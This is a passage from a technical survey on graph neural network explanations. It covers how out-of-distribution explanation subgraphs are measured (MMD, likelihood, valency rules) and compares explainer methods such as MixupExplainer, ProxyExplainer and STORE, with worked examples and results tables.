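For $n$ explanations $x_i$ and $m$ reference graphs $y_j$, the squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them:

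$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

With this kernel the result lies between 0 and 2. Papers usually compute it separately for each histogram and add the three values.

### A nitro group compared with nitrobenzene

Suppose the only reference graph is nitrobenzene and the only explanation is its nitro group, cut out by hard removal. With one graph in each set, the formula reduces to $2-2k(x,y)$. Let $\sigma=1$.

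In nitrobenzene, the six carbons and the nitrogen have three bonds each, and the five hydrogens and two oxygens have one. Half the nodes therefore have degree 3 and half have degree 1. In the nitro group alone, the nitrogen has degree 2 and the two oxygens have degree 1. Turning the first histogram into the second means moving 1/3 of the nodes from degree 3 to degree 2 and 1/6 from degree 3 to degree 1:

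$$W=\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac16\cdot 2=\tfrac23,\qquad k=e^{-(2/3)^2/2}=0.801,\qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2=0.399$$

Neither graph contains a triangle, so all clustering coefficients are 0 and the clustering MMD² is 0.

The nitro group's eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2. Nitrobenzene's are 0, 0.13, 0.23, 0.34, 0.57, 0.63, 1 and 1, followed by the mirror images of the first six around 1. Matching the two sets with the least total movement sends the lowest third of nitrobenzene's eigenvalues to 0, the middle third to 1 and the highest third to 2. This gives $W=0.228$ and an MMD² of 0.051. The three values sum to 0.450.

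That number is hard to interpret without $\sigma$. For the same two degree histograms, MMD² is 2.000 with $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.004 with $\sigma=10$. The formula printed in *GraphRNN* uses $W$ instead of $W^2$, which would give 0.567 at $\sigma=1$.

O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, compared three graph generators under different kernels, values of $\sigma$ and histogram bins, and found that any of the three could rank first depending on these settings. In some settings, the MMD even fell as they damaged the graphs more. They recommend deleting or adding a growing share of edges in the real graphs and choosing settings under which the MMD rises steadily with the damage. They also recommend reporting the MMD between the training and test graphs, which shows what value to expect from two sets drawn from the same distribution.

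Adding the three values is also questionable. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) points out that MMD has no absolute scale and that its values for different graph statistics are not comparable. It proposes a fixed-scale measure based on how well a classifier can distinguish the two sets of graphs.

### Ten methods on three molecular datasets

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed comparison of explainers by MMD in *D4Explainer*. Their method, also called D4Explainer, generates counterfactuals with a model trained partly to reproduce graphs from the dataset. They compared its output with that of nine other methods, using the test graphs as the reference, so a lower MMD is better. The other methods include the gradient methods SAExplainer, Grad-CAM and IGExplainer, and CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for a few edges whose deletion changes the prediction.

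| Method | Mutag: degree | Mutag: clustering | Mutag: spectrum | Mutag: sum | BBBP: sum | NCI1: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1593 | 0.0247 | 0.0417 | 0.2257 | 0.2162 | 2.2020 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1614 | 0.0002 | 0.0409 | 0.2025 | 0.2012 | 0.1987 |
| SAExplainer | 0.0940 | 0.0032 | 0.0412 | 0.1384 | 0.2028 | 0.2300 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1122 | 0.0083 | 0.0416 | 0.1621 | 0.1109 | 0.2045 |
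| IGExplainer | 0.1292 | 0.0000 | 0.0411 | 0.1703 | 0.1302 | 0.4688 |
| PGExplainer | 0.1475 | 0.0002 | 0.0418 | 0.1895 | 0.2435 | 0.2333 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.1800 | 0.0002 | 0.0419 | 0.2221 | 0.2322 | 0.2603 |
| CXPlain | 0.1734 | 1.2706 | 0.0417 | 1.4857 | 0.2163 | 0.2034 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.1172 | 0.0000 | 0.0380 | 0.1552 | 0.1264 | 0.1629 |
| D4Explainer | 0.1172 | 0.0000 | 0.0244 | 0.1416 | 0.0861 | 0.1359 |

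D4Explainer has the lowest sum on BBBP and NCI1, but SAExplainer's is slightly lower on Mutag. D4Explainer and CF-GNNExplainer have the same degree and clustering values on Mutag, so their sums differ only in the spectrum value. The other methods all have Mutag spectrum values between 0.0409 and 0.0419, and their order depends mostly on the degree histogram. On a fourth dataset, the synthetic BA-3Motif, D4Explainer again has the lowest sum (0.1810), and GNNExplainer (0.3700) is further from the data than random deletion (0.3442).

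An MMD is informative only alongside a measure of whether the explanations work, because a method that returned every test graph unchanged would have an MMD of exactly 0 and explain nothing. SAExplainer's MMD on Mutag is low, but its counterfactuals changed the prediction less often than those of D4Explainer and CF-GNNExplainer. Chen and colleagues averaged this rate over limits of up to 30% on the share of edges changed, and found 0.300 for SAExplainer, 0.765 for D4Explainer and 0.797 for CF-GNNExplainer.

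Two of the sums look wrong. Their clustering terms are 1.2706 for CXPlain on Mutag and 1.9769, close to the maximum of 2, for the random baseline on NCI1. Deleting edges cannot create triangles, and triangles are rare in molecules, so these values probably reflect a problem in the calculation. The published table also has no error bars and does not compare training graphs with test graphs. The gap of 0.0032 between SAExplainer and D4Explainer on Mutag is too small to interpret.

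Most of these values describe the complements of explanation subgraphs, not the subgraphs themselves. For explainers that normally select important edges, Chen and colleagues built the counterfactual from the least important edges. GNNExplainer's 0.2025 on Mutag therefore measures how unusual a molecule looks after its explanation is removed.

### Small subgraphs and large averages

*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) applied the same three statistics to the explanation subgraphs and to the completed graphs that a generator had built around each explanation. Benzene and Alkane-Carbonyl are molecular datasets with known motifs.

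| Sum of MMDs to the original graphs | MUTAG | Benzene | Alkane-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth motif alone | 1.032 | 1.147 | 1.479 |
| PGExplainer's explanation | 0.813 | 0.558 | 1.123 |
| Completed graph | 0.317 | 0.341 | 0.237 |

The ground-truth motif has the worst MMD on all three datasets. The nitrobenzene example would lead one to expect this, since the nitro group alone has no atom with three bonds, while half the atoms in the whole molecule have three. A small subgraph differs from full graphs by construction, so a high MMD means that the network's output on the bare subgraph is not very trustworthy, but not that the explainer chose the wrong edges. MMD is more suitable for comparing explainers whose outputs are meant to be full graphs, such as counterfactuals and completed graphs.

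PGExplainer scores 0.813 here and 0.1895 in the previous table, on what appears to be the same set of molecules. The two papers scored different parts of the graph and possibly used different settings, so their values are not comparable.

MMD also describes a set of explanations, whereas a user usually has one. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations are exactly nitrobenzene, one is the bare nitro group, and all reference graphs are nitrobenzene. The formula then gives

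$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{2-2k(x,y)}{100^2}=\frac{0.399}{10{,}000}\approx 0.00004$$

for the degree histogram. The bad explanation has practically no effect on the score.

The three histograms also contain no node features. Swapping the labels of a hydrogen in nitrobenzene and the carbon it is bonded to leaves the graph's structure unchanged, so all three MMDs are 0, but the molecule now has a hydrogen with three bonds, which is chemically impossible. This matters for the results above because D4Explainer generates only the edges and leaves atom and bond types to future work.

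The check can also miss the fractional edge weights that many explainers use during their search. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) identifies these weights as a mismatch with unweighted training graphs. If an evaluator thresholds the mask before computing the histograms, the histograms describe a graph without those weights.

### Distances inside the network

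An evaluator can instead compare vectors from the network being explained, which include the effect of node features. *MixupExplainer* (2023) did this for ground-truth motifs, using the last layer of a three-layer GCN. It measured the cosine between each original graph's vector and the vector of its motif alone, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Dataset | Average cosine | Average Euclidean distance |
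|---|---|---|
| BA-Community | 0.483 | 1.31 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.574 | 1.30 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.579 | 1.32 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| MUTAG | 0.775 | 1.07 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.962 | 0.213 |

The size of the shift varies widely between datasets. On Tree-Cycles, removing everything but the motif barely changes the vector, so extracting a subgraph does not always disturb the network much. On BA-2Motifs, the shift is large and the vectors also become less varied. The dataset has only two motifs, so all the explanations fall on two points.

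The distance between a graph and its explanation does not alone show that the explanation is out-of-distribution, because two ordinary molecules may be just as far apart. The natural baseline is the distance between pairs of training graphs. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) raises the related problem that a substructure's vector will naturally shift along dimensions that do not matter for the prediction. It therefore uses representative vectors from other graphs as anchors and describes each graph by its distances to them. A subgraph and its original graph count as aligned if these distances are similar.

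Being close to some real graph is not enough either. The toxic fragments that Amara and colleagues tested on MUTAG lay close to non-toxic molecules, so a check based only on distance to the nearest training graph could pass them as ordinary. Measuring the distance to graphs of the same predicted class would be more likely to reveal the problem.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, measured how the shift grows with the amount removed. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent each BA-2Motifs graph by two numbers. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the altered and the original graphs in this representation. KL divergence is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

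$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

Removing a small share of the motif's edges caused a small divergence, while removing the whole motif caused a large one. The motif alone was also far from the original graphs, but adding back 90% of the other edges brought it close to them.

This is good evidence that partial removal produces more ordinary graphs than complete removal, at least on BA-2Motifs. It is weaker evidence about the GNN under study, because the autoencoder is a separate model that processes only the adjacency matrix. Zheng and colleagues also trained it on the motifs and complements. The divergence shows that the autoencoder can distinguish fragments from full graphs, but a GNN could respond differently.

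### Likelihood under a fitted model

A density model assigns a probability to a single graph, so it avoids the averaging problem of MMD. GraphRNN, for example, adds nodes one at a time and decides for each earlier node whether to draw an edge to it. If $S_{i,j}$ is 1 when the $i$-th step draws an edge to node $j$ and 0 otherwise, the probability of a graph in a given node order is

$$p(S)=\prod_i\prod_j p\big(S_{i,j}\mid S_{i,<j},\,S_{<i}\big)$$

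To check an explanation, one can fit such a model to the training graphs, compute the explanation's negative log-likelihood (NLL), and see where it falls among the values for held-out graphs. The comparison must use held-out graphs because models fit their training data too well. On a set of small graphs with two communities, GraphRNN's average NLL was 28.95 for training graphs and 35.10 for test graphs. An explanation with an NLL of 35 would therefore be typical of held-out graphs, even though it would look unusual next to the training graphs.

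Size also distorts this check, but in the opposite direction from its effect on MMD. Nitrobenzene has 91 pairs of atoms and the nitro group has 3. If a model assigned probability 0.9 to every edge decision, the NLL would be 9.6 for the whole molecule and 0.3 for the fragment, so the fragment would appear far more likely than any molecule in the dataset. The evaluator has to compare graphs of similar size or use a model that assigns a low probability to stopping after three atoms.

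Likelihood and graph statistics can also disagree. On the same community graphs, an older generator, GraphVAE, had a better test NLL than GraphRNN (25.48), but its graphs were much further from the data, with a clustering MMD of 0.98 against 0.03. This may be partly because the two models define likelihood differently. A more basic problem is that a density model is usually a neural network trained on the same graphs as the GNN, so its output on a strange fragment may be no more reliable than the GNN's.

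### Domain rules

Rules can sometimes determine whether an explanation could have come from the data, without any fitted model. For a synthetic dataset, the program that generated the graphs provides a complete set of rules. In BA-2Motifs, for example, these rules exclude a house motif with no base graph attached.

For molecules, the usual rule is valency. The check adds up each atom's bonds, counting a double bond twice, and compares the total with the number the element allows, such as one for hydrogen or four for carbon. If the check rejects only atoms with too many bonds, every explanation made by deletion passes, because deletion never adds a bond. If it requires the exact number, the bare nitro group fails, because its nitrogen has lost the bond to the ring. Some chemistry software automatically fills open positions with hydrogens, so the fragment may still pass.

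*On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* (2022) mentions the percentage of valid graphs as a useful domain-specific addition to general measures. Explanation papers may use the word "valid" differently. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), validity is the fraction of input graphs for which a method finds a counterfactual. A molecule with a five-bonded carbon would count if the network changed its prediction, even though carbon normally forms at most four bonds.

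Other fields have their own rules. *ATEX-CF* (2026), a method that explains predictions by adding and deleting edges, gives the example of citation networks, where an old article cannot cite a newer one. Like a limit on the number of bonds, this rule restricts only added edges.

A graph that passes a rule check can still be unlikely. Methane, one carbon with four hydrogens, satisfies every valency rule but has far fewer atoms than a typical molecule in Mutagenicity, so a network trained on that dataset may have learned nothing relevant to it.

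## Finding subgraph explanations without misleading the network

An explanation subgraph can be correct without being plausible, but the explainer has to avoid relying on the network's output for implausible fragments during the search. Researchers have tried four ways to do this while still returning part of the input graph: comparing only real graphs, placing the candidate explanation inside a fuller graph, retraining a copy of the network to handle masked graphs, and checking the network's internal vectors as well as its output.

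Most of the papers evaluate their results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the ground-truth motif gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. AUC therefore measures agreement with ground truth, not faithfulness. A random ranking averages 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

### Comparing only real graphs

CoGE, which Faber and colleagues proposed after the misleading clique explanation, never runs the network on an altered graph. It runs the network on ordinary graphs, stores the vector computed for each node, and treats each graph as a set of vectors that carry weights summing to 1. The distance between two graphs is then an optimal-transport distance, the least total cost of moving the weights of one graph onto the nodes of the other. If node $i$ of the explained graph has vector $z_i$ and weight $w_i$, and a comparison graph $H$ has $m$ nodes with vectors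 $z'_j$, the distance is

$$d(w,H)=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\lVert z_i-z'_j\rVert,\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=w_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=\tfrac1m$$

CoGE picks the $k$ most similar graphs with a different label, $D_k$, and the $k$ most similar graphs with the same label, $S_k$. It then searches by gradient descent for the weights that minimise

$$\frac1k\sum_{H\in D_k}d(w,H)\;-\;\frac1k\sum_{H\in S_k}d(w,H)\;+\;d(w,G)$$

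The last term discourages unnecessary changes by measuring the distance to the explained graph $G$ with equal weights. A node gets a low weight if graphs of the same class contain similar nodes and graphs of the other class do not. The explanation therefore consists of the nodes with the lowest weights.

For example, suppose half the nodes of a graph form a clique and have the vector 1, and the other half form a tree and have the vector 0. Graphs of the same class look the same, while graphs of the other class contain only nodes with the vector 0. If the clique nodes have total weight $p$, the distance to the other class is $p$. The distances to the same class and to the equally weighted graph are both $|p-\tfrac12|$, so they cancel. The objective is then $p$, which is smallest at $p=0$, so the clique is the explanation.

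Faber and colleagues tested CoGE with $k=10$ on cycles and cliques. Its accuracy was 0.78 on cycles and 0.99 on cliques, compared with 0.43 and 0.73 for GNNExplainer. Most of CoGE's accuracy came from comparing graphs with those of the other class. When they replaced optimal transport with the distance between average node vectors, accuracy fell but stayed above that of the other explainers.

Each explanation requires access to the training graphs and the network's node vectors. An initial round of comparisons finds the most similar graphs. With $k=10$, every step of the search then solves 21 transport problems. The computation is feasible for molecules but grows with the product of the two graphs' sizes.

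CoGE's weakness is that it only compares classes and never tests what the network predicts without the explanation. On one mutagenic molecule, it ranked the nitro group first and a nearby carbon next to an oxygen second. A few non-mutagenic molecules also contain a nitro group, but only the mutagenic examples had both structures. The pair therefore describes the class well, but this doesn't show that the network's output depends on the carbon, because two structures that always occur together get similar weights whether the final classifier uses both or only one. CoGE also works with vectors that already contain information from neighbouring nodes, so importance can spread from a motif to the nodes around it.

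### Mixing the explanation into another graph

*MixupExplainer* keeps the usual test, in which the network's prediction should survive, but surrounds the explanation with material from a second graph. For a graph $G_a$, each training step works as follows:

1. Sample another graph $G_b$ from the dataset, ignoring its label.
2. Run the explainer on both graphs to get edge masks $M_a$ and $M_b$.
3. Keep the explanation of $G_a$ and everything except the explanation of $G_b$.
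4. Join the two parts with a few random edges.
5. Run the network on the mixed graph and adjust the explainer to bring the output closer to the original prediction for $G_a$.

If $A_b$ is the adjacency matrix of $G_b$, the weights of the mixed graph are

$$M^{\text{mix}}=\lambda M_a+(A_b-\lambda M_b)$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 by default. The two matrices occupy separate blocks if the graphs have different nodes. The method can be added to any explainer that learns a mask, and its extra cost is linear in the number of edges.

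The paper proves that the mixed graphs have the same distribution as the original ones, under strong assumptions. One is that the explainer has already found the right subgraph. This does not hold early in training, so the leftover part of $G_b$ may still contain the motif of the wrong class. Another is that the explanatory part of a graph is statistically independent of the rest. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* argues that real graphs need not satisfy this. In molecules, for instance, the atoms around a functional group depend on which group it is.

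The proof also leaves out the step that joins the graphs. The paper's mixed graph keeps the nodes of both inputs, so two 25-node graphs produce one with 50 nodes. In the earlier counting example, with perfect masks and one joining edge, a house mixed with the remainder of another graph has 6 + 20 + 1 = 27 edges, and a cycle mixed the same way has 26. The network that predicts "house" above a sum of 51 computes 54 and 52, so it classifies both as "house". The network that predicts "house" above a mean of 2.04 computes 1.08 and 1.04, so it classifies both as "cycle". Mixing therefore does not protect against a network that responds to size.

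In practice, replacing the bare motif with the mixed graph brought the network's internal vectors closer to those of the original graphs on BA-2Motifs, where the average cosine similarity rose from 0.579 to 0.901, and on MUTAG, where it rose from 0.775 to 0.852. On Tree-Cycles, the similarity fell slightly, from 0.962 to 0.953.

Mixing raised the AUC of PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs from 0.679 to 0.920, and that of GNNExplainer from 0.660 to 0.869. The gains on MUTAG were smaller, from 0.843 to 0.871 for PGExplainer and from 0.539 to 0.612 for GNNExplainer. The paper attributes the gains to the smaller shift and reports that the gains and the reduction in shift are strongly correlated. But the largest increase in cosine similarity was on BA-Shapes, a node-classification dataset with house motifs, where GNNExplainer gained only 0.006 and PGExplainer, already at 0.999, did not improve.

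The choice of $\lambda$ raises another doubt. The best value on BA-2Motifs was 0.1. According to the formula, the explanation of $G_b$ then keeps at least 90% of its weight, while the explanation of $G_a$ has at most 10%. The network therefore receives an almost intact $G_b$ with a low-weight copy of the explanation of $G_a$ attached. This input may well be ordinary, but it is far from the construction in the proof.

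### Generating the surroundings

ProxyExplainer, the method in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs*, trains a generator to build a completed graph around each candidate explanation. It uses the rest of the same input graph instead of borrowing from another. Its objective has two levels:

$$\min_{G'}\; I(G,G')-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde G\sim Q_{\phi^*}(\tilde G\mid G')}\,P(Y\mid\tilde G)\Big],\qquad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_\phi(\tilde G\mid G')\,\|\,P_{\mathcal G}\big)$$

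The outer level searches for a subgraph $G'$ that contains little information about the whole graph $G$ but whose completed graphs $\tilde G$ still lead the network to predict the label $Y$. The inner level trains the generator $Q_\phi$ to produce graphs from the data distribution $P_{\mathcal G}$. The completed graph must also carry as much information about the label as the explanation does.

The generator consists of two autoencoders. The first compresses the explanation and reconstructs it. The second compresses the remaining edges, adds random noise to the compressed vectors, and decodes a varied version of the surroundings. Adding the two outputs gives the completed graph. Since nobody can compute the distance to the true data distribution, the inner level uses the reconstruction error instead. If $\tilde p_{uv}$ is the generated probability of an edge between $u$ and $v$, $E$ the edges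 of the input graph and $\bar E$ its unconnected pairs, the loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{dist}}=-\frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\log\tilde p_{uv}-\frac{1}{|\bar E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\bar E}\log(1-\tilde p_{uv})$$

A second term keeps the compressed vectors close to a standard normal distribution. Training alternates between several updates of the generator and one update of the explainer.

The generator takes more computation than mixing because it outputs a probability for every pair of nodes. A protein graph with 284 nodes, the average in the D&D dataset, has over 40,000 pairs.

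The reconstruction loss can also teach the generator to restore label information missing from the explanation, which the constraint on label information was supposed to prevent. If the explainer leaves out the nitro group, the group becomes part of the surroundings, which the second autoencoder learns to reconstruct. A perfect generator would return nitrobenzene for every candidate explanation, and the network would always predict "mutagen". Only the term that limits information would still affect the explainer, and it pushes every edge towards the same probability. The noise reduces this leak by making the surroundings less exact than the explanation, but the method depends on the right amount of noise. A user can check for the problem by also completing random selections of edges. If the network keeps its prediction for those too, the completed graphs provide little evidence about the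 explanation.

In the published results, ProxyExplainer performed best of the six explainers compared on all six datasets. On MUTAG, its AUC was 0.977, against 0.863 for MixupExplainer and 0.832 for PGExplainer. Its average precision, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges belong to the motif, was lower, at 0.756. AUC can be high even when many top-ranked edges are wrong, because most edges in a molecule are outside the motif and easy to rank low. Removing the reconstruction loss sharply reduced accuracy on MUTAG.

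Chen, Salehi and Schafir (2026), in *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, extend this approach. They define an explanation as sufficient (it preserves the prediction) and minimal (it is compact), and derive from this definition that explanations and original graphs generally differ in distribution. To complete the graph, they combine parametric optimisation, as in ProxyExplainer, with non-parametric optimisation, as in MixupExplainer. They report better explanations on several datasets. The theory strengthens the case for completing the graph, but defining a good explanation does not stop a generator from leaking the label.

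### The same explainers on ten networks

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *From Binary to Continuous* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025), provides the strongest evidence against the published scores. It tested existing explainers on ten GCNs per dataset, each trained from scratch with a different random seed. Studies usually train one network and repeat only the explainer. In the ProxyExplainer paper, Grad-CAM, which has no random component, got exactly the same score in all ten runs, which suggests that this paper also used only one trained network.

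The table gives the average AUC from the 2024 ProxyExplainer paper, followed by the average over ten networks. Fluoride-Carbonyl is a set of molecules whose motif combines fluoride and a carbonyl group.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.734 → 0.672 | 0.906 → 0.847 | 0.935 → 0.729 |
| MUTAG | 0.832 → 0.533 | 0.863 → 0.799 | 0.977 → 0.614 |
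| Benzene | 0.793 → 0.541 | 0.611 → 0.555 | 0.845 → 0.584 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.660 → 0.778 | 0.811 → 0.444 | 0.934 → 0.678 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.702 → 0.784 | 0.706 → 0.664 | 0.758 → 0.718 |

ProxyExplainer no longer leads on most datasets. MixupExplainer is ahead on BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, and plain PGExplainer on the two carbonyl datasets. Results also vary widely between networks. The standard deviation of ProxyExplainer's AUC on MUTAG was 0.232, compared with 0.009 in the 2024 paper.

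Some of this variation may be correct, since networks trained from different seeds can rely on different features, and a faithful explainer's score against a fixed motif should then vary too. But an average of 0.444 is below chance, and the networks are unlikely to explain that, because PGExplainer averages 0.778 on the same dataset. Comparisons of these methods should therefore use several trained networks, and a ranking based on one network should be treated as provisional.

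### Training a copy that accepts weighted edges

Mixed and completed graphs still contain fractional edge weights during the search, unlike the training graphs. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such weights on BA-2Motifs by giving all motif edges one weight and all other edges another, then measuring a GCN's accuracy for each combination. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, a weight of 0.9 on the motif and 0.3 elsewhere changed a correct prediction into a wrong one, even though an explainer that had found the motif would produce weights like these.

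Their method, STORE, retrains the network to handle these inputs. It starts with the original network and an explainer trained on it, then repeats three steps:

1. Use the current explainer to mark the top-scoring edges of each training graph.
2. Give the marked edges high random weights and the other edges low ones, and retrain the network on both the weighted and the original graphs.
3. Train a new explainer on the retrained network.

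The share of edges marked shrinks from 90% in the first round to 70% and then 50%, or about 23, 18 and 13 edges in a 26-edge graph. Starting with large subgraphs keeps the early inputs close to the training data, and each round prepares the network for somewhat smaller subgraphs.

The weights come from two normal distributions with means $\mu_1>\mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, cut off at 0 and 1. The user chooses the gap $\Delta\mu=\mu_1-\mu_2$ and the probability $\alpha$ that a marked edge gets a lower weight than an unmarked one. These determine the spread:

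$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\mu}{\sqrt2\,\lvert\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\rvert}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, $\Delta\mu=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$ give $\sigma\approx0.11$. To keep nearly all weights between 0 and 1, STORE then draws $\mu_2$ from the range 0.23 to 0.27, so the weights average about 0.75 for marked edges and about 0.25 for other edges.

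Retraining raised PGExplainer's average AUC on all five datasets, with the largest gain on MUTAG (from 0.533 to 0.774). It hardly helped GNNExplainer, whose AUC changes ranged from −0.009 to +0.036. MixupExplainer improved on four datasets and got slightly worse on MUTAG. Standard deviations for PGExplainer remained as high as 0.23, so a single explanation can still be poor.

STORE needs the training data and the ability to train a new network. One round took about as long as training the original network and explainer on BA-2Motifs and Fluoride-Carbonyl, and somewhat longer on MUTAG. The first round gave a substantial improvement, so most of the benefit can come early. On MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl, AUC peaked after three rounds and then declined slightly.

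### Whether the copy still explains the original network

After retraining, the explainer describes a different network from the one the user asked about. The first version of the STORE paper returned the retrained network along with its explainer. The revised version, *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, returns only the explainer and calls the retrained network a surrogate for the original. It also measures how closely the two agree on unweighted test graphs:

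| | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | 93.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy of the copy | 92.6% | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| Same prediction from both | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Same prediction expected if errors were independent | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Overlap of their top-ranked edges | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate, but on MUTAG their predictions differ for one molecule in five. For those molecules, the copy's explanation accounts for a prediction that the original network did not make. A user can at least detect this by comparing the two predictions before using an explanation.

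The two networks may make the same prediction in different ways. Independent errors are a weak baseline, because any two networks trained on the same data tend to make errors on the same graphs. A better baseline would be a second network trained without the weighted graphs. The overlap of top-ranked edges is also hard to interpret. If the original explainer was unreliable, as the paper argues, agreement with it is not clearly desirable.

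The revised paper also includes a proof that one explanation fits both networks. The proof assumes that both networks are nearly as accurate as possible, that the task has only one valid explanation, and that if one graph contains another graph's explanation, the two have the same explanation. BA-2Motifs violates the last assumption. Adding one edge to a graph with a cycle can produce a graph with a house. The new graph contains the whole original graph and therefore its explanation, whatever that is, so the two graphs would need to have the same explanation even though their labels differ.

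Another experiment in the paper gives a more direct reason for concern. Chen and colleagues varied how they assigned weights during retraining, with these average AUCs for PGExplainer:

| Weights used in retraining | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.672 | 0.533 | 0.784 |
| Random for every edge | 0.631 | 0.513 | 0.763 |
| Higher for marked edges, uniform noise | 0.678 | 0.757 | 0.795 |
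| Higher for marked edges, normal distributions | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.802 |

Retraining with random weights did not help, even though it also teaches the network to handle fractional edges. This suggests that unfamiliar weights were not the whole problem. Retraining helped only when the weights indicated which edges the explainer had marked, so it seems to make the copy rely more on those edges than the original network did.

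Results on MUTAG are similar. The original network stayed accurate when the motif edges had low weights and the other edges had high ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it may use spurious background structures. The retrained network was more accurate when only the motif edges had high weights. That is an improvement for someone who wants a better classifier, but it could hide whether the original network relies on the background.

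### Matching internal vectors

The last approach leaves the network unchanged and still runs it on masked graphs, but does not judge those graphs by the prediction alone. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* shows why with a film review that a network classified as positive. GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts" on one run and "win academy awards" on the next, although the second phrase comes from a clause saying that the film won't win any. Both phrases lead to the same prediction, so an objective based only on the prediction cannot distinguish them.

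Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, add a penalty for differences between the network's internal vectors for the explanation and for the whole graph:

$$\min_{G'}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(f(G),f(G')\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{align}}(G,G')$$

CE is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. If the two graphs produce similar vectors at each layer, the later layers will process them similarly. Zhao and colleagues tried four versions of the penalty:

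- The direct version uses the squared distance between the two vectors.
- The anchor version compares the two vectors' distances to anchors, which are the centres of about 20 groups of similar vectors from the dataset.
- The Gaussian version turns those distances into probabilities of belonging to each group, and compares the probabilities by KL divergence. Distant groups then have little influence.
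- The mutual-information version trains another neural network to estimate how much information the two vectors share.

Anchors make the penalty depend on the direction in which a candidate differs from the whole graph, as well as on the distance. Suppose the whole graph has the vector (0, 0), and the centres of two groups, used as anchors, lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Candidates at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally far from the whole graph, so the direct penalty is 1 for both. The first candidate's distances to the centres change only from 3 to 3.16, for an anchor penalty of 0.05, while the second candidate's distances change to 4 and 2, for an anchor penalty of 2. If the two groups correspond to different classes, the second candidate has moved in the direction that matters for the prediction.

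With the Gaussian version, PGExplainer's AUC on Mutagenicity rose from 0.837 to 0.959, and GNNExplainer's from 0.749 to 0.793. PGExplainer reached 0.928 with the direct version, so most of its gain does not depend on the more elaborate penalties. Explanations also varied less from run to run. Zhao and colleagues ran each explainer five times and counted the differences between the sets of top six edges. PGExplainer's average fell from 3.42 to 1.15 on Mutagenicity and from 1.38 to 0.13 on Tree-Grid, a dataset with grid motifs attached to a tree. GNNExplainer remained unstable on Mutagenicity, where its average fell only from 4.78 to 3.85.

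This approach takes moderate extra work. The user needs access to the network's internal vectors and has to cluster them once, but doesn't need a graph generator or a second classifier, except in the mutual-information version. The user also has to tune the weight $\lambda$, because a large value makes the explainer put too little emphasis on the prediction.

In *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that matching a whole graph's vector directly can lead the explainer to select irrelevant edges too, because the vector mixes explanatory and irrelevant structure. Their method, IDEA, first learns to split each vector into two parts, training one to give the classes similar probabilities and the other to preserve the prediction. It then subtracts the first part from the whole graph's vector and compares the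 remainder with the explanation's vector, using their distances to a set of learned prototypes. They report average improvements of 4.45% in AUC and 48.71% in precision over earlier explainers. Their objection to direct matching is sound, but IDEA depends on an extra trained component, and a poor split could remove information the network uses.

### A test with a biased network

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that could settle the doubts about retrained copies. They built a dataset called MixMotif from three motifs (cycle, house and grid) and three base graphs (tree, ladder and wheel), with the motif as the label. In the clean version, every combination was equally likely. In the biased version, each motif appeared on its own particular base graph 80% of the time, so a network could often predict the label from the base graph alone.

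The network trained on clean data was 98% accurate on both clean and biased test graphs. The one trained on biased data was 99% accurate on biased test graphs but only 77% accurate on clean ones, so it clearly depended on the base graph. A faithful explainer's explanations should therefore match the motif less closely for this network than for the one trained on clean data.

| AUC against the motif | Clean network | Biased network |
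|---|---|---|
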